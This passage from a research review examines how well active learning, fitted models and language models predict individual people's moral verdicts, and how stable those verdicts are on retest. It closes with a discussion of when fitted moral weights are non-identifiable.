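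Active learning also lost most or all of its advantage when the model was badly wrong about how people decide, for instance when people used if-then rules or features missing from the model. This is a serious concern for everyday cases, which have missing details and interacting considerations. Active learning did worst with people who changed their minds late. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, it was often no better than random questions and sometimes worse, because the program was still choosing questions to suit the old weights. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more influence, but a researcher would need some idea in advance of when people tend to change their minds.

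In simulations by Flanigan and Si, a model could learn a person's weights from fewer questions when the person could report indecision. With five considerations, the total error in the learned weights could be at most 2. At a moderate level of indecision, an active learning program that used "can't decide" answers brought the error below 0.05 after about 25 questions. When the simulated people had to choose, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though they answered exactly as the model assumed. A "can't decide" answer is informative because it means the considerations on each side nearly balance. Flanigan and Si caution that their simulated people reported indecision honestly, whereas real people might use the option to avoid thinking.

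Response times could add information without extra questions. Kim and colleagues analysed 22,451 judgements by Americans on the Moral Machine and found that people tended to answer faster when the model predicted their choice with higher certainty. A quick answer may therefore mean one option seemed much better, though in an online study it could also mean the person didn't read the case.

A fixed list of questions that proved informative about earlier respondents is a simpler alternative to active learning, and Keswani and colleagues propose using such a list as a benchmark for future studies. The list can't adapt to an unusual person, but that person's early answers also can't skew the choice of later questions. Everyone who completes the list judges the same cases, which makes it easier to compare each person with the group.

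## Can a language model predict a person's verdicts from examples or a description?

Every personal model so far has had to be fitted to the person's answers. With a large language model, a researcher can instead put information about someone into the prompt (the text the model receives) and ask how that person would judge a new case. The model itself doesn't change, but it has already learned a lot about how people think from its training text, which might make up for having few answers from the person.

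A language model's prompt can contain a person's past verdicts, a description of their background or personality, or their own words about their life and values. For everyday cases, the most encouraging results come from giving the model past verdicts along with the person's reasons.

### Past verdicts

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest test of prediction from past verdicts. It used data from 132 people who had each decided 40 times which of two patients should get the only available kidney, based on each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Eight language models read 20 of a person's decisions and predicted the other 20. Dickerson and colleagues also fitted two conventional models to the 20 decisions that the language models had read: a small neural network and a decision tree, which sorts cases with a short series of yes-or-no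 questions, such as whether a patient is over 40.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. In one version of the test, people had to choose a patient, and in the other they could also choose to flip a coin.

| | Must choose: no examples | Must choose: 20 examples | Coin allowed: no examples | Coin allowed: 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight language models | 58.6 | 58.4 | 46.5 | 47.8 |
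| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 64.2 | 47.2 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 57.2 | 47.5 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 48.2 | 43.3 |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6 | – | 71.1 |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4 | – | 76.1 |

No language model came within 12 points of the decision tree in either version. When people had to choose a patient, the examples helped four language models and hurt the other four, so the average barely changed.

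The fitted models show that 20 decisions contain enough information for much better predictions, but most of that information may not be personal. In another experiment with the same data, Dickerson and colleagues trained models on 30 decisions from each of the 132 people, without telling the models who had made which decision. The best of these crowd models predicted 77.6% of people's last ten decisions when they had to choose a patient. The personal decision tree did no better, and the personal neural network did about five points better. The comparison is rough because the test decisions differed. Still, it suggests that the fitted models mainly learned what most people prefer, such as giving the kidney to the younger patient, and that the language models did not learn even this from 20 examples.

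Language models can also learn these preferences through training. Qwen-3-14B, a fairly small model, predicted 58.0% of the last ten decisions before Dickerson and colleagues trained it on the pooled decisions, and 76.7% afterwards. Perhaps some models have strong tendencies that 20 examples in a prompt don't override. In a related task, both DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking. All eight models are old by now, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the newest, gained the most from the examples, so current models may do better.

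Results for everyday cases are more favourable. *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs* (Lee and Goldwasser, 2025) studied the eight most active commenters on "Am I the Asshole?", who each gave between 1,782 and 2,857 verdicts. GPT-4o read a few of a commenter's past comments and predicted whether that person would find the conduct in another post acceptable. The F1 scores below are averaged so that condemning and excusing count equally. The last column covers the two most lenient commenters, who condemned less than 8% of the posts they judged.

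| In the prompt | All eight people | Two most lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Random comments by other people | 72.2 | 64.5 |
| Random comments by the same person | 75.0 | 73.3 |
| The person's verdicts on similar posts, with post titles only | 72.9 | 67.0 |
| The person's full comments on similar posts | 76.8 | 72.9 |
| The person's comments on posts with similar value conflicts | 78.1 | 73.1 |

For the two lenient commenters, giving GPT-4o a random selection of their own comments raised the score by almost nine points, and choosing more relevant comments didn't raise it further. GPT-4o had probably just learned that they rarely condemn anyone, which is a person effect. Across all eight people, choosing relevant comments added another two or three points. That gain is closer to person-by-case disagreement, because it depends on how the person judges a particular kind of case.

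The best results came from retrieving the person's comments on posts that involved a similar conflict of values. A language model first identified the conflict in a post, such as one between a partner's emotional needs and personal freedom. This method can find useful comments on unrelated topics, because a quarrel about a wedding may raise the same conflict as one about money.

The wording of the comments also mattered. Verdicts with only the post titles were hardly more useful than strangers' comments, while full comments raised the score by about four more points. Unlike a bare "not wrong", a comment usually explains the verdict, so it can reveal which consideration decided it.

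Lee and Goldwasser also trained separate, smaller language models on each person's verdicts. Even with more than a thousand verdicts per person, the best type of model scored only 70.9. This is the reverse of the kidney result, probably because predicting a verdict on a family quarrel first requires understanding a story.

The eight people in the study have each judged about two thousand strangers, so they are hardly typical. GPT-4o may have seen some of the posts and comments during training. The study doesn't compare its predictions with the majority verdict on each post, so the gains show that a person's own comments are more useful than other people's, but not that the method beats a good model of the crowd's verdicts.

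### Assigned descriptions

A description is much easier to get than a long record of verdicts. Researchers often give a language model a *persona*, a short description of someone it should play, such as a 50-year-old woman from Brazil with left-wing views.

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 500 personas on 131 everyday dilemmas about relationships. Each persona combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Four language models rated each dilemma from 1 (the writer is clearly to blame) to 5 (the others are). Liu and colleagues had picked dilemmas that divided human judges, whose average rating was 3. Without a persona, GPT-4o averaged 2.86, so it blamed the writer slightly more than people did.

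Ideology and personality had the largest effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the writer least and authoritarian-right personas most, while social class made no significant difference. Three of the four models showed similar patterns, but all their persona groups averaged below 3.

Liu and colleagues note that these patterns resemble findings from psychology. For instance, they cite research in which older adults judged harmful outcomes more severely, and their 60-year-old personas blamed the writer more than younger personas did. But they did not compare the personas' ratings with those of real people who fitted the descriptions, and a model's ratings can shift in the right direction without matching anyone's. Suppose that 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals would blame the writer of a post. A model that always blames the writer when it plays a conservative, and never when it plays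 a liberal, would get the direction of the difference right. But it would predict the verdicts of only 55% of the people in each group correctly, and it would turn a 10-point difference between the groups into a 100-point one. This is a real risk with everyday cases, because liberals and conservatives rank most everyday wrongs in nearly the same order.

A shift in a model's verdicts may also have little to do with the persona's content. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing a dilemma's point of view, or asking for the explanation before the verdict, systematically changed whom the models blamed, even though neither change added moral evidence. Cases near the boundary between verdicts were the least stable. Verdicts can therefore be expected to vary somewhat with a persona's wording, whether or not the model has learned anything about such people.

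The choice of model also matters. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as various personas. The models were fairly similar in how much their scores differed between personas. But the consistency of their scores within a persona varied more than tenfold, and depended almost entirely on the model's family. Real people of a given kind have only one level of consistency, so most of these models must be wrong about it.

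### Matching a group's disagreement

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compares language models with groups of real people rather than individuals. Each of its everyday dilemmas from Reddit has about 32 human verdicts. A language model rewrote the posts so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise them from their training. Each of ten models then judged every dilemma as many times as people had. The measure of success was the gap between the share of people who found the conduct acceptable and the share of the model's answers that did. If 60% of people and 90% of a model's answers accept the conduct, the gap is 30 points.

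The best individual models, all from OpenAI, had an average gap of 25 points. Pooling the answers of all ten models reduced the gap to 22. Models given personas with the ages and genders of the forum's users did slightly worse than OpenAI's models without a persona. So did models given personas with politics inferred from the forums where people posted.

The models' verdicts were close to people's where at least nine in ten people agreed, but the gap widened as disagreement grew. In the most divided dilemmas it was about 30 points for the pooled models and 34 for OpenAI's. This may be because the models often gave nearly the same verdict every time, rather than because they have unusual values. A model that always gives the majority verdict has a gap of only 5 points when 95% of people agree, but 45 points when 55% do.

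The models' reasons for their verdicts were also less varied than people's. The researchers sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 types. The models' ten most common types made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up only 35.2% of theirs. Nine types were on both lists, so the models mostly overused values that were also popular with people. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's. Some of this contrast is unsurprising, because many people wrote the human reasons and only a few models wrote the others.

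To bring the models closer to people, the researchers developed *Dynamic Moral Profiling*. It works in four steps:

1. Count how often people mention each of the 60 values across all dilemmas.
2. Adjust these frequencies for each topic, such as family or work. The method uses a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions, which lets a topic differ from the overall pattern but keeps it from straying too far.
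3. For each dilemma, randomly draw as many value profiles as there are human verdicts. A profile lists a few values and their importance, for example honesty 0.5, compassion 0.3 and autonomy 0.2.
4. Ask the model to judge the dilemma once with each profile, then compare the resulting verdicts with people's.

The profiles don't contain the human verdicts, so the model must still infer what each set of values implies. Profiles based on the six moral foundations did not improve predictions, which fits the earlier evidence that the foundations are too coarse to separate everyday cases.

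Dynamic Moral Profiling reduced the average gap from 22 points to 8, a reported 64.3% improvement, but the value frequencies it used came from people's reasons about these same dilemmas. The result on 300 new dilemmas is a better guide to how the method would perform elsewhere. There, the gap fell from 24 points to 11, a 54.2% improvement.

The improvement was largest in the most divided dilemmas, where the gap fell from 31 points to 5. But if between 40% and 60% of people accept the conduct in each of these dilemmas, a program that answered "acceptable" exactly half of the time would miss by at most 10 points, and by about 5 on average. Almost any source of variety in the answers would therefore close most of the gap on these dilemmas. The low average gap across all dilemmas is better evidence that the profiles do more than add randomness.

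Even a perfect match with the distribution of a group's verdicts wouldn't show which person gives which verdict. Suppose 70% of people accept some conduct, and the model accepts it in 70% of its answers. If we randomly assign one of those answers to each person, the chance that it matches the person's verdict is:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

Predicting the majority verdict for everyone would be right 70% of the time. So a model that accurately represents a group's disagreement can be worse at predicting individual members' verdicts than a crowd model that ignores it.

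A researcher could replace the random profile with one person's actual values. This would work only if people could say what decides their verdicts.

### The person's own words

Studies that simulate specific people give some idea of how much a person's own account helps. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer speak with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered long surveys twice, two weeks apart. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received different information about each person and predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes.

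| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic description | 60.4% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Demographics and a paragraph about oneself barely helped prediction, which is further evidence against relying on personas. The interview helped much more, closing half of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people agree with themselves when asked again, which is a rough ceiling on accuracy. The interview and survey together closed two thirds of the gap.

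Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes simulations of 2,058 Americans with an accuracy of about 72%, or 88% after this adjustment. In Park and colleagues' data, the best simulation would score 92% on the adjusted measure and always giving the most common answer would score 75%, so the adjusted figure should not be read as the share of a person's individuality that a simulation captures.

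These questions covered topics such as politics, religion and trust in institutions, and didn't ask for verdicts on cases. The study also included games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with another player, which are arguably closer to moral choices. In these games, the extra information didn't reduce the average error, which was 0.29 with the interview and survey, 0.27 with demographics alone, and 0.21 for people's own repeated choices.

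Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested how well a language model could use an interview to predict a person's answers to moral and social dilemmas. An AI interviewer asked each of 46 adults ten open questions and a few follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas, which Su and colleagues had adapted from psychology experiments and set in everyday scenes. GPT-5 predicted their answers from the interviews.

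GPT-5 predicted a participant's answers correctly 40.0% of the time when given their full interview and 39.2% of the time when given no information about them. Choosing the most common answer among the other participants was correct 40.7% of the time. Most questions had three to five options, so 40% is better than guessing, but the interview added almost nothing. With only 46 participants, the study could have missed a small benefit, but its estimates rule out a benefit larger than about three percentage points. Nobody answered the dilemmas twice, so we don't know how much higher any model could have scored.

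Su and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine 453 wrong predictions by GPT-5 on the multiple-choice questions. For 85% of them, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives, so GPT-5's errors seldom came from overlooking or misreading useful evidence.

In a second check, Claude saw only the interviews and the questions, because knowing the person's choice can make irrelevant remarks look like evidence. It found relevant material for 52% of the combinations of person and question, but an explicit statement about that kind of situation for only 9 out of 782. When there was relevant material, the option it supported was the person's choice 35% of the time. Predicting the most common answer instead would have been right in 48% of the same cases. No human checked Claude's labels, but a model from another company reached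 similar conclusions.

The interviews did contain information about personality. GPT-5 was much better at guessing participants' self-reported personality types after reading the follow-up questions as well as the first ten. But general traits rarely determine how a person judges a dilemma. Someone who truthfully says that she values honesty and hates to hurt people might or might not tell a friend that the friend's wedding speech is dull.

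This may be why Park and colleagues' interviews helped and these did not. A life story often reveals a person's politics and religion, which are closely related to many survey answers. The two studies also differ in length, size and the models they used, so this explanation is uncertain. But it fits Lee and Goldwasser's finding that people's own words helped when they were about particular cases.

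Su and colleagues suggest asking people about specific trade-offs they have faced rather than about their values in general. They had already tried four such questions with 26 participants, including one about a rule the person holds and a time they broke it. Accuracy was 39.4%, compared with 40.2% for the same people's original interviews. They conclude that the questions need to resemble the dilemmas more closely. An interview of such questions would be hard to distinguish from a collection of the person's past verdicts and the reasons for them.

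## Would the same person give the same verdict again?

The methods described so far use a person's past verdicts to fit and test a model, which assumes that the person would give much the same verdicts again. Suppose Ann rates Poe's late loan at 4.5 today but would rate it at 3.0 next week. A model that predicts 3.5 is off by one point today and would be off by half a point next week, although neither the loan nor the model has changed.

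Researchers measure how often people repeat their verdicts by asking them to judge the same cases more than once. Most of the evidence comes from life-and-death cases.

### Trolley problems a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all UK nationals, to judge six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone could save five people through an act that would kill one. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), where 4 meant neither. The characters had new names in the second round to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. The table shows three of the dilemmas and the average for all six.

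| Dilemma | Changed their rating | Crossed the midpoint | Correlation between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | 30% | 8% | 0.61 |
| Footbridge | 48% | 10% | 0.72 |
| Gas | 56% | 20% | 0.55 |
| Average of all six | 49% | 14% | 0.66 |

About half of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. Many of these changes only made an opinion stronger or weaker, but 14% of the time participants crossed the midpoint, going from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. These crossings averaged 3.6 points, so most were more than small shifts around the middle of the scale.

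The correlation measures how well participants kept their positions relative to one another. It can be fairly low even when few people change their answers, as in the transplant dilemma. Most people probably rated that dilemma alike, so a few large changes were enough to lower the correlation.

More than half of participants (54%) crossed on at least one of the six dilemmas, so the crossings did not come from a handful of careless people. If everyone had a 14% chance of crossing on each dilemma, about 40% would cross on none of them (0.86⁶); the actual figure was 46%. Only 5% of participants gave exactly the same rating both times on every dilemma.

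### Kidney choices over two weeks

With only two answers, it's hard to tell whether someone is always unsure about a case or just had an off day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, therefore repeated questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. Excluding people who gave fewer than 300 answers left 19 participants in one study and 52 in another.

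They measured *response stability*, which is how often a person gives their own most frequent answer to a repeated case. Someone who chooses patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, but a person who tossed a coin every time would average about 62% over ten repeats, because the score counts whichever answer came up more often.

On pairs where almost everyone favoured the same patient, average stability was at least 99%. In the larger study, it was 86–88% on the three pairs that divided participants. The smaller study had only one pair as divisive, and its average stability was 90%. Boerstler and colleagues put the rate of changed answers on controversial pairs at around 10–18%, although the figures for these four pairs imply 10–14%. Individual stability varied widely, from 50% to 100% on the divisive pairs in the larger study. Only five of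 that study's 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six repeated pairs.

Personal models would be most useful on cases that divide people, but these also seem to be the cases on which individuals are least consistent.

Participants don't seem to have changed their answers because they were rushing. On the divisive pairs, they took a median of eight seconds to give an answer that went against their usual choice, and about six seconds to give other answers. They also changed their answers more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the usual model of choices between two options predicts.

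Boerstler and colleagues also looked at *model stability*, or how much models fitted to the same person's answers on different occasions agree. In the larger study, models fitted to two sessions with the same person made the same prediction for 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73% for models of two different people. People's judgements therefore seem only slightly closer to their own earlier judgements than to a stranger's.

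But the comparison is unfair to the participants, because each within-person model used the answers from a single session, while the models of different people used the answers from all of their sessions. A model fitted to fewer answers contains more error, which lowers agreement. To check how large this effect can be, Boerstler and colleagues generated answers from a fixed rule with no mistakes and fitted a model to each simulated session. These models agreed on only 89% of pairs, so about half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions could come from having too few answers.

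Boerstler and colleagues conclude that people change how they decide from one session to the next, because models fitted to real participants agreed less than those fitted to the fixed rule. However, models fitted to someone who kept the same weights but wavered on close calls would also agree less than the rule's.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger study of the same kind in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), with eight features per patient. They analysed responses from 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent on two pairs in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

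The models also showed some sign of drift. Models fitted to two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of response stability and again at the median of model stability, and 153 people fell in the less stable half both times. They report that the importance of different features shifted strongly over time for this group, with a correlation of 0.74. But their measure adds up the shifts between successive sessions, so it can never fall. It would rise even for someone whose weights only fluctuated around the same values.

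A test of old models on new answers is more convincing. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to one session and used it to predict the later ones. For the least stable group, the error rate rose as participants answered more questions after that session. This happened for three of the four sessions used for fitting. Random variation of a constant size would not produce such a trend, though a gradual loss of attention might.

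Less stable people were also harder to predict in general. When each person had their own neural network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were less stable on both measures than for the 147 who were more stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a single language model trained on everyone's pooled answers. Some of the extra error is unavoidable, because a model can't get every answer right if the person doesn't always give the same answer to the same case.

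### The noise ceiling

The *noise ceiling* is the best accuracy any model can reach, given that people don't always repeat their own answers. Suppose Ann has an 86% chance of choosing A each time she sees a pair of patients, which is about the average stability on a divisive pair. The best fixed prediction, that she will choose A, is right 86% of the time. A model could do better only if it had information that changed from one occasion to the next, such as how tired she was.

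Two of Ann's own answers agree less often than this. They match if she chooses A both times or B both times:

0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 76%

A model can predict Ann's verdict better than one of her own earlier answers does. That earlier answer may have been unusual for her, whereas a model fitted to many answers can average out the unusual ones.

Most retests ask each person the same question only twice. This shows how often the two answers agree, but not the ceiling, which is the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting that person's answers. If two answers to a yes-or-no question agree 76% of the time on average, the ceiling lies between 76% and 86%. It is 86% if the person is equally unsteady on every case, and 76% if they always give the same answer to 52% of the cases and toss a coin on the other 48%. Park and colleagues' participants repeated 79.5% of their survey answers two weeks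 later, but for the same reason this is only a rough guide to how well a simulation could do.

How good a model's accuracy looks depends on the ceiling set by people's own consistency. Cousins and colleagues tested personal models of kidney choices that were right 89–90% of the time. If people repeat their choices about 99% of the time on easy pairs and 87% on divisive ones, the ceiling for a mixture is somewhere in between, and these models may already be close to it. That might be why a more flexible model barely improved on a weighted sum. For everyday dilemmas, Deng and colleagues' personal models were right 63.4% of the time, which would be good if the ceiling were 70% but poor if it were 95%.

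Ratings have a ceiling too. Suppose that each of Ann's ratings is the sum of her stable view of the case and an error that she would not repeat. A model that knew her stable views perfectly would still miss the errors, so on average its R² would be:

maximum R² = 1 − error variance / total variance

If the errors on two occasions are independent and equally large, this is also the correlation between Ann's first and second ratings, known as the retest reliability. For example, if her ratings have a variance of 2.0 and the errors have a variance of 0.4, both are 0.8. Predicting that her second ratings will equal her first would give an R² of only 0.6, because both sets of ratings contain errors.

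In Over and Greenberg's study of everyday cases, the models' median R² was 0.47. If the highest R² any model could reach were 0.8, a typical model would account for 59% of the predictable variation (0.47 / 0.8). The crowd's average ratings also predict some of the variation included in that 59%.

The 0.8 is hypothetical, and we can't replace it with the 0.66 from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas, because their correlation compares different people's ratings of one dilemma, while R² concerns one person's ratings of different cases. But we can use the 0.66 to make a rough estimate of the error in Over and Greenberg's cases. It implies that 34% of the variance within a dilemma is error. If the same were true of Over and Greenberg's cases, where the variance within an average case is about 1.44, the error variance would be about 0.49. The other 0.95 would reflect consistent differences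 between people, including how harshly they judge in general.

The ceiling also depends on how much the average ratings differ between cases. With a standard deviation of 0.8 or 1.2, the two values tried earlier, the ceiling would be about 0.76 or 0.83 respectively, or slightly lower if people differ much in general harshness. A ceiling of 0.8 is therefore a reasonable guess if people are as consistent about everyday cases, such as late loans, as they are about trolley problems, but they may not be.

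### Retests of everyday cases

Little of the retest evidence concerns everyday cases. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong caution that their results may not apply to judgements about family, friends or colleagues, or about matters less serious than death. They found that their average retest correlation of 0.66 was not unusual compared with those for other moral tests. For the five parts of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, for example, one earlier study reported correlations of 0.68–0.82 and another 0.46–0.75. But each of those scores combines several answers to general questions, which makes it more stable than a single verdict.

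Verdicts on everyday cases could be more stable than verdicts on trolley problems, because people have more experience with things like broken promises. Everyday verdicts could also be less stable, because everyday cases leave out more of the facts, and Ann might fill in the gaps differently the second time.

A recent experiment provides some direct evidence, although its main subject was social influence. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) had 2,159 people each judge two of 135 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?". Participants said whether the writer was at fault and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. Some then saw how Reddit users had divided on the dilemma, how certain the users on each side sounded, or both. A control group instead chose a topic label. Everyone then gave their verdict and confidence again,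 without having seen any arguments.

Chen and colleagues call a judgement "weakened" if the person changed their verdict, or kept it but became less confident. The two cases are worth separating because someone who goes from "certain" to "somewhat certain" still gives the same verdict.

| What participants saw | Changed verdict | Same verdict, less confident | Weakened (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
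| Nothing about other people (control) | 3.2% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| How certain each side was | 6.6% | 4.0% | 10.6% |
| How people had divided | 8.9% | 7.0% | 15.9% |
| Both | 5.2% | 6.9% | 12.1% |

Seeing how other people had split tripled the rate of weakened judgements, from 5.3% to 15.9%. It also nearly tripled the rate of changed verdicts, though 91% of verdicts stayed the same. Participants who learned that they were in the minority weakened their judgements 27.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those in the majority. Among participants who were not already fully confident, 25.9% became more confident without changing their verdict after seeing the split, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

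The control group amounts to a small retest of everyday cases, and only 3.2% of its verdicts changed. But participants answered again within minutes and could easily remember their first answers, so the figure would probably be higher over a week or a month. The dilemmas were also unusually divisive. Chen and colleagues chose 105 of the 135 because at least 30% of Reddit users had taken the less popular side.

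The experiment suggests that anyone collecting verdicts to fit a personal model should ask for them before showing what other people think. Otherwise the model may partly learn how people respond to others' opinions. Reddit comments carry the same risk.

A proper retest with everyday cases would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask people who have rated 130 cases to rate 30 of them again a few weeks later. *Decision-making in everyday moral conflict situations* (Singer, Kreuzpointner and colleagues, 2019) introduces 40 everyday conflicts, each with an altruistic and an egoistic option, which researchers could use to retest choices instead of ratings.

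### Noise, learning or a new view

When someone gives a different answer to the same case, the change may be noise, meaning that their answers vary while their view stays the same. It may come from learning, if judging many cases helps people work out what they think. Or they may have changed their mind for a reason, such as an argument or an experience. Noise limits how accurately any model can predict their answers, while learning and changes of mind make old answers out of date.

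Asking a third time helps to tell them apart. Suppose Ann has a fixed probability p of answering "wrong", and her first two answers differ. If her answers are independent, the chance that the third matches the second is:

[p(1 − p)² + p²(1 − p)] / [2p(1 − p)] = ½

If all changes in verdict were noise, the third answer would match the second in half of those cases, whatever p is. If it matches in clearly more than half, some people have probably changed their views.

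Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 241 of their participants a third time. People who had crossed the midpoint between the first two rounds were more likely than others to cross it again between the second and third, with an odds ratio of 4.94. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take this as a sign that the changes did not generally last. But the odds ratio doesn't show that most people changed back. If 32% of those who had crossed did so again, compared with 9% of the others, the odds ratio would be nearly 5 and the overall rate would match the 12% they observed. About two thirds of the people who had crossed would then have stayed on their new side a week later.

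Their other evidence against reasoned change is stronger. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Participants who scored higher on tests of reflective or open-minded thinking were not consistently more likely to change their answers. People may not always know why they changed their answers, but there is little evidence that reflection caused most of the changes.

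Apparent noise in a person's answers may also have a pattern. Surdina and Sanborn (2017), in *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, had students answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire six times in one sitting and analysed answers from 66 of them. The changes were fairly small. After the first round, a model with two sources of variation, one for harm and fairness and another for loyalty, authority and purity, fitted somewhat better than a model with one source. So a student's answers about loyalty and authority might all be slightly higher in one round than in the next.

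If this also happens with verdicts on cases, collecting more answers in one sitting won't average out all of the error. Suppose Ann is in an unusually strict mood about loyalty when she rates 130 cases. The model will overestimate how much loyalty matters to her, and testing it on held-out cases from the same sitting won't reveal the mistake, because she judged them in the same mood. A few cases that she rates on another day would be a better test.

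Choices alone often can't show why someone's judgement changed. In Keswani and colleagues' study, the more consistent participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have found out what mattered to them, or grown tired and started ignoring the other features. A model should reflect the change in the first case but probably not in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

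Without a person's reasons, a model has to balance the risk of copying a chance answer against the risk of missing a real change of mind. Suppose Mia usually calls a certain kind of lie wrong, but her latest answer is "not wrong". If her answers are just noisy and she gives her usual one 86% of the time, a model that always copies her latest answer will be right only 76% of the time. If she has changed her mind and now says "not wrong" 86% of the time, a model that sticks to her old answer will be right only 14% of the time. Giving recent answers somewhat more weight is a compromise, but asking Mia again is better. If she says "not wrong" several more times on different days, the model should follow her new view.

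Mia could also be shown both answers and asked which one she stands by. This would be especially useful for describing her views, not just predicting her next answer, because the answer she gives most often may not be the one she would defend. She might say that she misread the case, has changed her mind, or can't decide.

If Mia can't decide, neither answer is a mistake for the model to correct, and its output should be that she could go either way. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients can choose one today and the other tomorrow while following the same policy. They also note, however, that the patients themselves do care about the outcome.

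## Do a person's verdicts show what that person values?

Even if Mia's answers never changed and a model predicted all of them correctly, we still might not know what she values, because people use "moral preference" to mean at least three different things. It can mean the weights that produce her verdicts, what she would do when the choice is real and requires her to give something up, or what she would endorse after learning the facts and thinking the matter through.

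A person's moral verdicts can differ from how she acts and from what she would conclude after more thought. Mia may say it's wrong to tell a friend that you're busy when you aren't, because she gives honesty a lot of weight. She may also tell that lie herself most months. And if she thought about it for an afternoon, she might decide that tact matters more than she had assumed. A researcher who claims to have learned Mia's moral preference could mean the weight she gives honesty in her verdicts, the way she acts, or the view she would reach on reflection, so it helps to check how well her verdicts support each claim.

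### When different weights fit the same answers

A model can recover how much weight a person gives each moral consideration only if the considerations vary separately across the cases. Suppose Mia rates three cases, each involving a lie and a betrayal that are equally serious. Her ratings would not be enough to work out how much weight she gives to each.

| Case | Lying | Betrayal | Mia's rating |
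|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly dating a friend's ex and denying it | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Passing on a friend's secret and denying it | 6 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Hiding profits from a business partner | 8 | 8 | 4.0 |

If the starting value is 0, any two weights that add up to 0.5 fit these ratings exactly. Mia may care only about lying, only about betrayal, or about both. These possibilities lead to very different predictions for a lie to a stranger about one's job (6 for lying, 0 for betrayal) and for openly helping a friend's rival (0 for lying, 6 for betrayal).

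| Weight on lying | Weight on betrayal | Lie to a stranger | Helping the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 |

Statisticians call such weights *non-identifiable*. Asking Mia about a hundred more cases of the same kind wouldn't help, because each would reveal only the sum of the two weights. If the held-out cases also combined lying with betrayal, testing the model on them wouldn't expose the problem, because all three sets of weights would have an R² of 1.

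Fitting procedures often return a single answer anyway. A penalty on large weights would favour equal weights, because splitting a total evenly gives the smallest sum of squares. A hierarchical model would also use other people's answers, so if most of them minded betrayal more than lying, it would estimate the same for Mia. Both guesses are reasonable, but Mia's own answers don't support them over the alternatives.

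In practice, considerations usually overlap only partly. If the scores for lying and betrayal have a correlation of r across the cases, the overlap multiplies the error variance of each weight by:

1 / (1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.9, Mia would have to judge about five times as many cases for the model to estimate her weights as accurately as it could with no correlation. With a correlation of 0.99, she would have to judge about 50 times as many.

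Kidney studies can avoid most of this problem. Keswani and colleagues drew the patients' features independently and at random for most of their pairs, so patients with many dependents were no more likely than others to have waited a long time. This is harder with everyday cases. A researcher can describe a lie that betrays nobody, but a betrayal that upsets nobody is hard to imagine, and readers may add facts of their own to make sense of it.

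### The reasons behind a weight

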